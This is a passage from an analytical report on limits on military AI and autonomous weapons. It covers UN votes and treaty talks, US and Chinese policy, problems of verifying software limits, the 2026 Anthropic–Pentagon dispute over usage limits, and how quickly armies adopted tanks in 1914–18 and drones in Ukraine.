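Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has worked since 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calls such weapons "morally repugnant". ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in August 2026 he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly appealed for binding rules and warned that a race towards greater autonomy was already well under way.

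Most governments agree with them, at least in their UN votes. The General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The full Assembly passed another in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). A further resolution received 163 votes in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

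The few states that have not supported these resolutions matter more than their number suggests. Russia has opposed them from the start. The United States voted for them in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists China, India, Israel and Turkey among the states that abstained in 2024, and notes that many of the abstaining states are investing heavily in military AI. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained. Ukraine is fighting Russia and the other five fear they may have to, and all six seem to have wanted to avoid limits on the weapons they could use.

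Surveys also find that people generally disapprove of autonomous weapons but make practical exceptions. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries published in 2021, about three in five people opposed their use. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Both conditions would be present in a major war. The experiments on nuclear weapons described earlier had similar results, yet American leaders still avoided using nuclear weapons. Weak public opposition therefore does not prove that leaders would feel free to use autonomous weapons.

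Gas and blinding lasers were stigmatised partly because they cause distinctive injuries, which autonomous weapons do not. A drone strike causes the same wounds whether a pilot or a program chose the target. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objects instead that such weapons reduce human life to data and machine operations. This is a serious moral argument, but it is harder to show in a photograph than the injuries of gassed soldiers.

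Disgust at autonomous weapons may still come later. CNAS points out that people did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone had used them. A massacre caused by faulty software might make people see the horror of autonomous weapons, as Hiroshima did with the atomic bomb. But by then armies might depend on these weapons. CNAS argues that states find it easier to give up a weapon before it has become part of their forces and gained advocates there. Gas had few such advocates in 1939, but autonomous weapons already have them in the United States. Vincent reports that Project Agincourt, the team planning the Autonomous Warfare Command, has its own chief executive, Owen West.

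### Where to draw the line

A promise to fight without AI would be far vaguer than "no gas", but a ban on one well-defined use might be clear enough. CNAS notes that the limits on submarines and bombers failed because of how armed forces used these weapons in war, not because states could not define a submarine or a bomber.

The UN and the ICRC propose banning autonomous weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and those that target people. The second ban is clearer. Like the ban on blinding lasers, it defines a weapon by its purpose, so it should still apply as technology changes. An army would also give up a lot by accepting it, since armies now use small drones to attack individual soldiers as well as tanks.

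*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft by a UN expert group, would forbid attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons and forbid states to make or acquire any that cannot comply with the laws of war. States could keep a few of the forbidden weapons for training and developing countermeasures. Most of this restates existing law, which already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. The new part is a call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a given attack met that standard.

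China's proposal is much narrower. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it described the weapons it had in mind as lethal, free of human control from start to finish, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. That year it also said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Few generals want a weapon they can't switch off, so a ban on these terms would require China to give up almost nothing.

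| Proposed limit | Backers | Could an enemy tell that someone had broken it? | What an army would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons with unpredictable effects | UN secretary-general, ICRC | Rarely, since each army would say it had tested its own | Little, in its own opinion |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | UN secretary-general, ICRC | Sometimes, from who was hit and whether jamming had cut the radio link | A lot, against infantry |
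| Human judgement and control suited to the context | UN expert group's draft | No | Depends on the reading |
| No autonomous weapons that nobody can stop | China | Hardly ever | Almost nothing |
| No small armed drones, with or without AI | CNAS, as an example | Yes | A great deal |

The limits on military AI that an enemy could check are generally the ones that would weaken an army most. Gas was easier to limit because armies could give it up entirely without losing a weapon they relied on, and could see whether the enemy had done the same.

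Some analysts think all these definitions cover the wrong thing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, whatever fires the shot. This would bring decision-support systems under the rules. It would also make it harder to distinguish decision support from autonomous attack, since the same software can recommend a target to an officer and, hours later, attack one by itself.

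### The UN talks

The protocol on blinding lasers belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2023 they asked their expert group to formulate the elements of an agreement, but left open whether it would be binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript.

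Countries that agreed on a text could still disagree about what it meant. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to human control set no new legal standard and did not require constant control at every stage of a weapon's use. It also said that the work should not lead to a binding treaty.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the members' decision shrank. Løvold wants a treaty and is scathing about the outcome, but news reports agree with him on the main facts. Russia began by blocking the agenda. A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year.

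By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. They had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", a term few of those present could explain. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still proposed negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to that phrase, and delegates said privately that its representatives had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three the members had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

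The expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028, and its members will then decide whether the result should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

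States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. The landmine treaty has also lost members since Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave it. They were at peace but thought they might soon need the mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the great powers didn't join would not bind them in a war with one another. It could still restrain their allies, and perhaps add to the stigma against these weapons.

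### What the great powers have said they will do

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons. It does not ban any, as Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the update, told reporters when it came out, according to Breaking Defense (2023). A commander who judges that the situation calls for an autonomous weapon can fire it and comply with the directive, even though nobody approves the individual targets.

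On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within ninety days and review it every year after that. CSIS says the purpose was to keep pace with what AI can do. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would protect American and allied troops if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Whatever the revised text contains, the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive again, so other states can learn little from it about what American forces would do in a major war. The directive may matter more as an internal restraint, because an army that has to test its weapons in peacetime will know better which ones it can trust.

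The United States also published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states promise to review new weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The promises are not binding, and most describe what a careful army would do anyway. The February version also asked states to keep people in control of nuclear use, but the November version left this out. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a new declaration of principles, but China and the United States did not.

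China talks more favourably about a ban than Russia or the United States does, but it defines the weapons it would ban so narrowly that it would give up very little. Russia openly rejects new rules. In a 2024 paper for the UN talks, cited by JURIST, it argued that delegates must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. All three countries can point to the existing laws of war, which forbid indiscriminate attacks by any means and also applied to the bombers and submarines of 1939.

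#### Human control of nuclear weapons

The two strongest powers, the United States and China, have agreed on one limit on military AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

The Lima statement is short and has no definitions or inspections, and Biden left office two months later. It mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep people involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. A president who made the decision freely, but based on a false warning from an AI system, would still be keeping to the Lima statement. Russia has made no such joint statement, and it reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet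 system built to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

This line is nevertheless the most likely to hold in a major war, because each side would probably keep to it even if the other did not. A leader gains little from giving software the power to start a nuclear war, and would lose authority over his own forces by doing so. The exception is a state that fears it could not respond to a sudden strike in time. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, although as far as outsiders know, even that system leaves the last step to officers in a bunker. CNAS finds that new arms agreements tend to build on old ones, so a modest statement could also make it easier to discuss AI in warning systems, on which the two governments have no agreement.

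### Why limits on software are hard to verify

A state that keeps a promise because it fears reprisal needs to know whether its enemy is keeping the promise too. States can count missile silos and warships by satellite, but they can't inspect a drone's software that way.

Reading a weapon's code might not help either. Tan notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that armed forces treat them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The code is the same in both cases. Only the crew's orders differ, and a commander could change those by radio on the first day of a war.

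Scharre and Lamberth discuss four remedies in their CNAS review, and find weaknesses in each.

**Inspections.** States could let outsiders examine their weapons and the software in them, but the inspectors might learn how to defeat those weapons. Researchers are working on ways to prove how a program behaves without revealing the program, which would help. The bigger problem is that a state could install different software on its whole drone force soon after the inspectors left. Cheating on a missile treaty is harder to hide because building missiles takes months and leaves traces.

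Permanent monitors could watch for changes in the code. But armies update software for innocent reasons too, and Scharre and Lamberth warn that a routine fix on the eve of a war might set off an alarm and convince the other side that it was being cheated. Manufacturers could instead build the permitted code into chips that nobody can rewrite. Armies would strongly object, because drones need constant changes to keep up with enemy jamming. Even if states agreed to inspections, Scharre and Lamberth think they would be a weak remedy unless someone solved the problem of updates.

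States could ignore the software and restrict features that anyone can see, such as a weapon's size, range, payload or numbers. If they feared swarms of small drones that kill people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those with human pilots. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did something similar. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, both nuclear and conventional, because nobody could tell the two apart from a distance. Under such bans, each side gives up far more than the capability it is worried about. Since Scharre and Lamberth described this approach in 2022, small armed drones have become so important in Ukraine that few armies would now consider giving them up. Civilian drones are also easy to arm.

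An agreement could set rules for how autonomous systems behave and leave each state to program them as it liked. Autonomous warships might have to keep a certain distance from other vessels, or give a recognisable warning before firing. The other side could check compliance by watching. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement for crewed ships in 1972 to stop dangerous manoeuvres at sea. But watching does not work for anything that happens out of sight, such as AI in nuclear command, and a ship that followed the rules throughout peacetime could receive new software overnight. Rules of this kind could prevent a war from starting by accident, but they would do much less once it had started.

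**Limits on chips.** The largest AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips by restricting the American equipment used to make them, even though the factories were in Taiwan. Governments might use such bottlenecks to limit military AI. This works only if the forbidden capability needs those chips, and better methods keep reducing the computing power a given task requires. Export controls also encourage the target to build its own factories. Limiting chips restricts how much AI a country can have but not how the country uses it, since the chips that train a model to read medical scans could also train one to find artillery.

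Inspections and permanent monitoring would be the first safeguards to end in a major war, since no belligerent would let enemy inspectors into its bases. Each side would then have to detect violations itself. Treaties without inspectors have worked this way, including the Geneva Protocol on gas, because soldiers can tell when they have been attacked with gas. Violations of most limits on AI would be harder for the other side to detect.

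### Refusal by suppliers

Governments have usually been able to count on the companies that arm them. The German dye industry made poison gas for the army in the First World War. But the most capable AI comes from firms that earn most of their money from civilians and whose engineers can easily find other jobs. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google did not renew the contract, and other companies took over the work. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025.

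A much harsher dispute broke out in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January Hegseth told his department to require all suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic refused to give up the two limits. Hegseth threatened to declare the company a risk to the military supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

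Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the demand in late February. He argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. On surveillance, he said the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data the government can legally buy. Anthropic also pointed out that it had supported many other military uses, including intelligence analysis and operational planning.

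The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do. Aircraft makers, for example, do not choose which targets their aircraft bomb. Officials argued that elected leaders and the law set the limits on military action, and that a commander in a crisis could not stop to ask a supplier for permission.

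Both arguments have some force. A democracy has good reason not to let unelected company directors make military policy, and an army can't safely rely on a product that its maker might withdraw. But a company can normally choose what it sells, and the makers of a new technology are often the first to know where it fails. The limits would have made little practical difference if the Pentagon really had no plans for the two uses, and Anthropic had little need of them if it trusted the Pentagon's assurances and existing law, but each side cared about who would decide in future cases that neither could yet describe.

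On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously used for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The Arms Control Association, which favours limits on autonomous weapons, calls these actions coercive and unprecedented. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar principles on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the company accepted lawful use as the standard. Anthropic went to court in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism, while an appeals court in Washington let a separate designation stand for the time being.

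Anthropic kept its own model within the limits it had chosen, or at least refused to sign them away, but it did not stop the Pentagon from pursuing either use with another company's model. A single company's refusal can restrain an army only while its product is much better than the alternatives, or while the army is switching to one of them. A six-month delay is short in peacetime and might matter in a major war, but the government could then use the Defense Production Act and would have the support of a patriotic public and many of the company's own engineers.

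Several firms that refused together would be harder to replace than one, but competition for contracts discourages this, as OpenAI's quick agreement suggests. In a war between the United States and China, refusal would also restrain the United States much more than China. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and no large Chinese AI firm has publicly refused to work with the army. American officials could therefore present any refusal by an American firm as help to the enemy.

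Suppliers can also train a model to decline certain tasks. This gives them some influence inside classified networks, where they often can't see what their customers are doing. But it does not restrain an army that trains its own models, or one that downloads a model whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that make it work). The army can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing those tasks, and nobody outside would know.

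## How quickly do armies take up a new technology once a war is on?

Armies adopt new technology much faster in war than in peace, because they have more money, more urgency and daily evidence of what works. Britain did so with tanks in the First World War, and Ukraine has done so with drones since 2022. The US Navy, which was at peace for most of the period, took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully. Speed matters for AI because even a government that decides to use it without restraint needs working systems and trained people before the fighting ends.

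### Tanks, 1914–18

In October 1914 Ernest Swinton, a British army engineer, proposed an armoured vehicle on caterpillar tracks that could cross trenches and destroy machine guns. The army had been using such tracks to haul heavy guns since 1908. The War Office watched a tractor trial in February 1915 and was unimpressed. Winston Churchill, who then ran the navy, set up a separate committee, so the navy oversaw much of the early design work. A prototype passed its test on 2 February 1916 and the government ordered 100 more. Crews began training in June, and on 15 September tanks went into action at Flers–Courcelette, on the Somme.

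About a third of the 49 tanks available that day broke down or got stuck before they reached their starting points. The rest helped to capture the village of Flers, but the attack gained about three kilometres at most and did not break through. Churchill complained that the army had wasted the surprise by not waiting until it had more tanks. *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918* (Blaber, 2015) counters that the tank was still being developed, and was too unreliable and too easily hit by artillery to break through by itself.

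| Battle | Months since Swinton's proposal | Fighting tanks | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somme, 15 September 1916 | 23 | 49 | About a third never reached the start |
| Cambrai, 20 November 1917 | 37 | 378 | 179 out of action on the first day, 65 through enemy fire and 71 through breakdowns |
| Amiens, 8 August 1918 | 46 | 430 | 38 in action three days later |

At Cambrai the tanks crushed the barbed wire, so the British could attack without a long bombardment to warn the enemy. They advanced several miles on the first day, but a German counter-attack soon took back much of the ground. At Amiens the Allies advanced more than eleven kilometres on the first day. Only 85 tanks were available by 10 August, according to The Tank Museum's *The Battle of Amiens*, and six were still working on 12 August, according to 1914-1918-online. A return for the following week listed 738 tanks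 in France as fit to fight, but that total included 250 obsolete machines that the army had withdrawn from service and others that were far from the front.

Tanks wore out quickly. Hugh Elles, the commander of the Tank Corps in France, estimated that the newest heavy model would run for 200 miles before vital parts of its tracks failed. Exhaust fumes leaked into the cabin, and after eight hours in action a crew needed two days' rest. Elles complained in April 1918 that new tanks were arriving without spare parts. A superior blamed Churchill, by then minister of munitions, for pushing factories to finish tanks at the expense of spares. The factories were behind anyway, and in July they delivered a third of what they had forecast in March. They also kept making an obsolete model well into 1918, because manufacturers wanted long runs of a fixed design while the Tank Corps wanted every improvement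 at once.

Repair crews did more than the factories to keep tanks in the field. Between 8 August and 27 September 1918 they took in 582 damaged or stranded tanks and gave up on only 14. Blaber suspects that more tanks could have fought in those months if the Tank Corps had not been saving men and machines for 1919, when many in London expected the decisive battles. Two days before the armistice, 240 tanks were with the fighting brigades and 205 at training schools.

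Tank tactics lagged behind the tanks themselves. J. F. C. Fuller, a Tank Corps staff officer, complained after Amiens that infantry commanders whistled for tanks as if they were taxis. He wanted the tanks to silence machine guns so that the infantry could advance, while the infantry dealt with the artillery that could destroy the tanks. This worked for units that had trained together, such as one tank battalion and the Australians it supported. Most units had not trained together, and they had no time to do so once the army was advancing every day. Commanders scattered their tanks in small groups, which made each tank easier to hit. German gunners were also improving, and the share of tanks they knocked out rose from about 25% in August to about 40% in September.

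Germany did much better at countering the tank than at copying it. It built only about twenty of its own, and its largest tank attack, in April 1918, used thirteen. The field guns and mines it used against tanks were cheaper, and its army already knew how to use them.

Britain went from a proposal for the tank to a mass tank attack in about three years, which was extremely fast by peacetime standards. But the war ended 26 months after tanks first went into action, before Britain had enough tanks, spares and trained infantry to sustain a large attack for more than a few days.

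### Why innovation in wartime is different

The political scientist Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), explains why war speeds up some kinds of military change much more than others. In peacetime there is no enemy to show which ideas are wrong. According to E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion*, Rosen starts from the idea that innovators need a "new theory of victory", an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it. He found that such a theory usually succeeded when respected senior officers created a career path for the younger officers who believed in it, such as the one that let American naval pilots rise to command aircraft carriers. This takes about a generation, because the younger officers have to become admirals.

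Rosen did not think that getting results every day made it easy for an army to innovate in wartime. An army learns fast when it knows what it is trying to achieve and can measure it, as when gunners learn to hit tanks. It learns slowly when it measures the wrong thing, because its headquarters collects information to suit that measure and the reports keep looking reasonable. For example, a staff that judges attacks by the trenches they capture will value tanks for crushing wire, and may never collect evidence on what tanks could do to enemy headquarters and supply dumps further back. Even after someone spots the mistake, the army still has to design the new method, build what it needs and train for it before the war ends. Rosen concluded that wartime innovations often come too late to affect the outcome much.

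This suggests that AI will spread fastest in wartime for tasks where success is easy to count, such as getting drones to their targets. It also suggests that an army that measures its progress by the number of targets it strikes will think its AI is succeeding even if it isn't winning the war.

### Drones in Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine had a few hundred military drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, and by 2025 it was making millions a year, Eliot Cohen writes in the introduction to *War and the Modern Battlefield* (Jones and Daniels, 2025). In October 2025 Ukraine said it was using about 9,000 a day. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that usually cost less than $1,000 and that a pilot steers into the target using an onboard camera. Ukrainian sea drones have helped destroy or damage more than 30% of Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

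Part of the explanation is that the drones are cheap and Ukraine could buy most of the parts from China. Ukraine also stopped testing weapons in the usual way. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that approval of a new uncrewed system used to take one to two years and can now take two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when a drone is bad, his unit just stops using it. Ukraine adopted new software quickly too. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* set out to explain why Ukrainian volunteers could field useful military AI in weeks when much of the Pentagon could not with far more time and money. Its author, Gregory Allen, told DefenseScoop (2023) that this speed was the first thing that surprised him.

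Some of Ukraine's top commanders at first resisted FPV drones because the drones looked crude, but they gave way when troops at the front insisted.

#### Jamming and AI guidance

Russia responded by jamming the radio link between pilot and drone. One remedy, which uses no AI, is to send the pilot's commands through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone and can't be jammed. Russia took an early lead with these drones, and Ukraine, whose leaders again had doubts, had to catch up.

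The other remedy is last-mile targeting, in which software steers the drone to a target the pilot has already selected. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that does this for about $300. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report which found that AI assistance raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the strikes were still not very precise.

If those figures are right, the module is well worth its price. Suppose a drone costs $500 and reaches its target 15% of the time, so each success costs about $3,300 ($500 / 0.15). With the module, the drone costs $800 and succeeds 75% of the time, so each success costs about $1,070. The module would pay for itself if it raised the success rate from 15% to 24%, so it is worth buying even if the benefit is much smaller than reported. It also saves pilots' time, which is scarcer than drones. But a drone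 that reaches its target doesn't always destroy it, and the success rate was measured in early 2025 and may have fallen after nearly two years of Russian countermeasures.

Other figures deserve more suspicion. StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026) says that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets that month. If Ukraine was still using 9,000 drones a day, about three-quarters of them would have had to hit something. The figure could be right if output has grown or if many of the drones drop several bombs and fly home, but it is probably best read as a claim by one side in a war.

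#### What people still do

Drones that recognise targets, follow them and navigate without satellite signals are in regular use in Ukraine, but large coordinated groups of drones that find and attack targets by themselves are mostly still being announced or tested. The head of The Fourth Law said in January 2026 that claims about swarms were "overstated", although his company sells autonomy and he had a commercial reason to say the opposite. According to Steckler, every uncrewed system in the war still needed at least one pilot as of August 2026, and many needed a whole crew. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, also says that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator.

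People generally choose a drone's target, decide whether to attack it and fly most of the way, and software takes over for the final approach. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, which suggests it did not expect to need far fewer soon. Soldiers say a new FPV pilot takes about three months to become even minimally effective.

#### How Russia copied and countered

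Neither Ukraine nor Russia has kept a technical lead for long. Both make millions of drones a year, and investigators have found the same American processors, Nvidia's Jetson line, in both sides' drones. Russia gets them through unofficial dealers despite export controls.

The contest over long-range drones in 2026 shows how quickly armies now respond to each other's new weapons. Ukraine developed cheap interceptors to shoot down Russia's propeller-driven drones, and *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia stepped up its attacks with both propeller-driven drones and faster jet-powered ones. On 28 August Russia launched 96 strike drones, about 70% of them jets, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). A month later Ukraine was shooting down 55% of the jets, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia planned to spend $12 billion on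 jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). Ukraine was meanwhile sending more than 300 long-range drones a day into Russia. Zelensky wanted 1,000, but that target is not evidence that factories could make that many.

Ukrainian jamming has also lost some of its effect on Russia's guided bombs. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the bombs became much more accurate during 2026, which researchers attribute to upgraded satellite guidance. AI is therefore only one of several ways to beat jamming, and an army will often prefer whichever is cheapest and ready first.

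The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that armies can adopt cheap weapons very fast when they are fighting for survival. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, which after more than four years of war is still mostly limited to steering the last part of a flight. Both sides have also been able to buy Chinese parts throughout, which would not be the case in a war between the United States and China.

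### Eight barriers in the United States

The American armed forces have spent most of this time at peace, or in wars that did not threaten the country. Jake Steckler, a former army aviation officer and now a research scholar at GovAI, used autonomous drones as a test case to find out what slows the military's adoption of new technology. In his paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he sorts the obstacles into eight groups and considers which of them a total war with a country such as China would remove.

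| Barrier | What it means | One of Steckler's examples | In a total war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Software has to see, navigate and decide in smoke, clutter and deception | The best object-detection software that fits on a small device does about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Officers fit new tools into old habits | The army treated drones as assistants to its helicopters | Strong at first, then gives way |
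| Bureaucratic processes | Rules on choosing and buying equipment | Two offices shared responsibility for buying one drone, the Switchblade | Speeds up quickly |
| Political obstacles | Congress, lobbying and public protest | Congress repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring an ageing drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Factories, parts, workers and investment | Chinese drones make up 90% of the American commercial market | Output rises, but some parts stay unavailable |
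| Testing and evaluation | Proof that a system works and is safe | An uncrewed helicopter flew a year after its contract, then needed six years for clearance | Faster, with a minimum standard |
| Integration complexities | Training, doctrine, repairs, airspace and radio frequencies | A warship's captain put off an AI update during fighting with the Houthis in 2024 | Still hard |
| Oversight constraints | People have to approve missions and the use of force | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some loosening, but commanders keep their authority |

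Culture can make an army slow to accept a new technology and just as slow to drop a version that doesn't work. From 2014 the army paired its Apache attack helicopters with a drone called the Shadow, partly because the drone was familiar. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle, and some units left theirs behind when they went to war. The army still kept the pairing until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the Shadow.

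The industrial barrier worries Steckler most in a war with China. American drones depend on Chinese batteries, on minerals refined in China and on simple chips, a market China increasingly dominates. American law bars Chinese components from weapons, and one manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive". A Ukrainian drone maker told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. Higher wartime spending could cover American wages, but it couldn't buy any motor that only China makes in quantity.

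Integrating new technology into a force is less visible and may take just as long. Thousands of drones need charged batteries, repair crews, and rules to keep them from colliding with aircraft or jamming each other. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the US Air Force's ability to integrate AI into the whole force matters more than invention. Even proven equipment takes time to integrate. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have F-16 fighters, but the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them consistently.

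#### What became of Replicator

The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in August 2023. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. The official timeline was 18 to 24 months, but by the end of that period, in August 2025, the programme had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each and had already struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine.

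Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. To start quickly, the programme took its money from the army, navy and air force rather than waiting for its own budget. The services then insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the drones. Replicator also came without new doctrine, so units received drones with little guidance on how to fight with them. In 2025 the Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

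Other American programmes have gone better. SpektreWorks, a firm that may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed. American forces were using it in combat against Iran less than a year later. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, which offered more than $1 billion in contracts, ranked entrants partly on how fast they could produce drones. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone won the first round by more than ten points. Both programmes succeeded by copying or buying designs that other countries had already proved in war, and neither depended on advanced autonomy.

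#### How much would a war change?

Steckler thinks a total war would remove most political and bureaucratic barriers, but that what the armed forces had already built and trained with would still matter far more than anything they improvised. The Second World War supports both points. The United States set up a board to direct its whole industry within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but it had already been expanding production for two years. It also rushed the B-29 bomber into service before testing was complete, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to the enemy.

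A war with China might not be total, though. American troops in Iraq urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, but because the war never threatened the United States itself, the vehicles were delayed for several years, which led to hundreds of deaths. If Americans saw a war over Taiwan as distant, Congress and the services might keep many of their peacetime habits. A war that lasted only a few weeks would end before any of the barriers to adoption could be removed.

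### What is known about China

Outsiders know much less about how China's armed forces use AI. The firmest evidence is about its industry. China makes more than 80% of the world's commercial drones, and Cohen judges its manufacturing and shipbuilding to be considerably stronger than America's. Chinese factories could probably make enough cheap drones for a war, which American factories can't yet do.

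Contracts give some idea of what China's military wants. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study, examined 343 of its AI equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that it was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Many of the contracts were for autonomous vehicles, and others were for intelligence analysis, maintenance and logistics. The study is old, and secret purchases would not appear in it. In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles through Beijing. The parade shows that China has built them, but not that its units can fight with them.

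China is also preparing to fight against AI. Steckler cites reports that it trains soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms and attack its computing centres. This training suggests that China expects to face a lot of AI and thinks the systems can be fooled.

China has clearly lowered the industrial barrier, one of Steckler's eight. Its record on culture and integration is hard to judge because its forces have not fought a large war since the invasion of Vietnam in 1979. Chinese officers can study the war in Ukraine closely, but they can't have learned what Ukrainians and Russians have learned by fighting it. The Communist Party's tight control over the army could help it to impose new equipment. That control could also discourage junior officers from reporting that the equipment doesn't work, which was the American army's problem with the Shadow.

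### Does electricity's timetable still apply?

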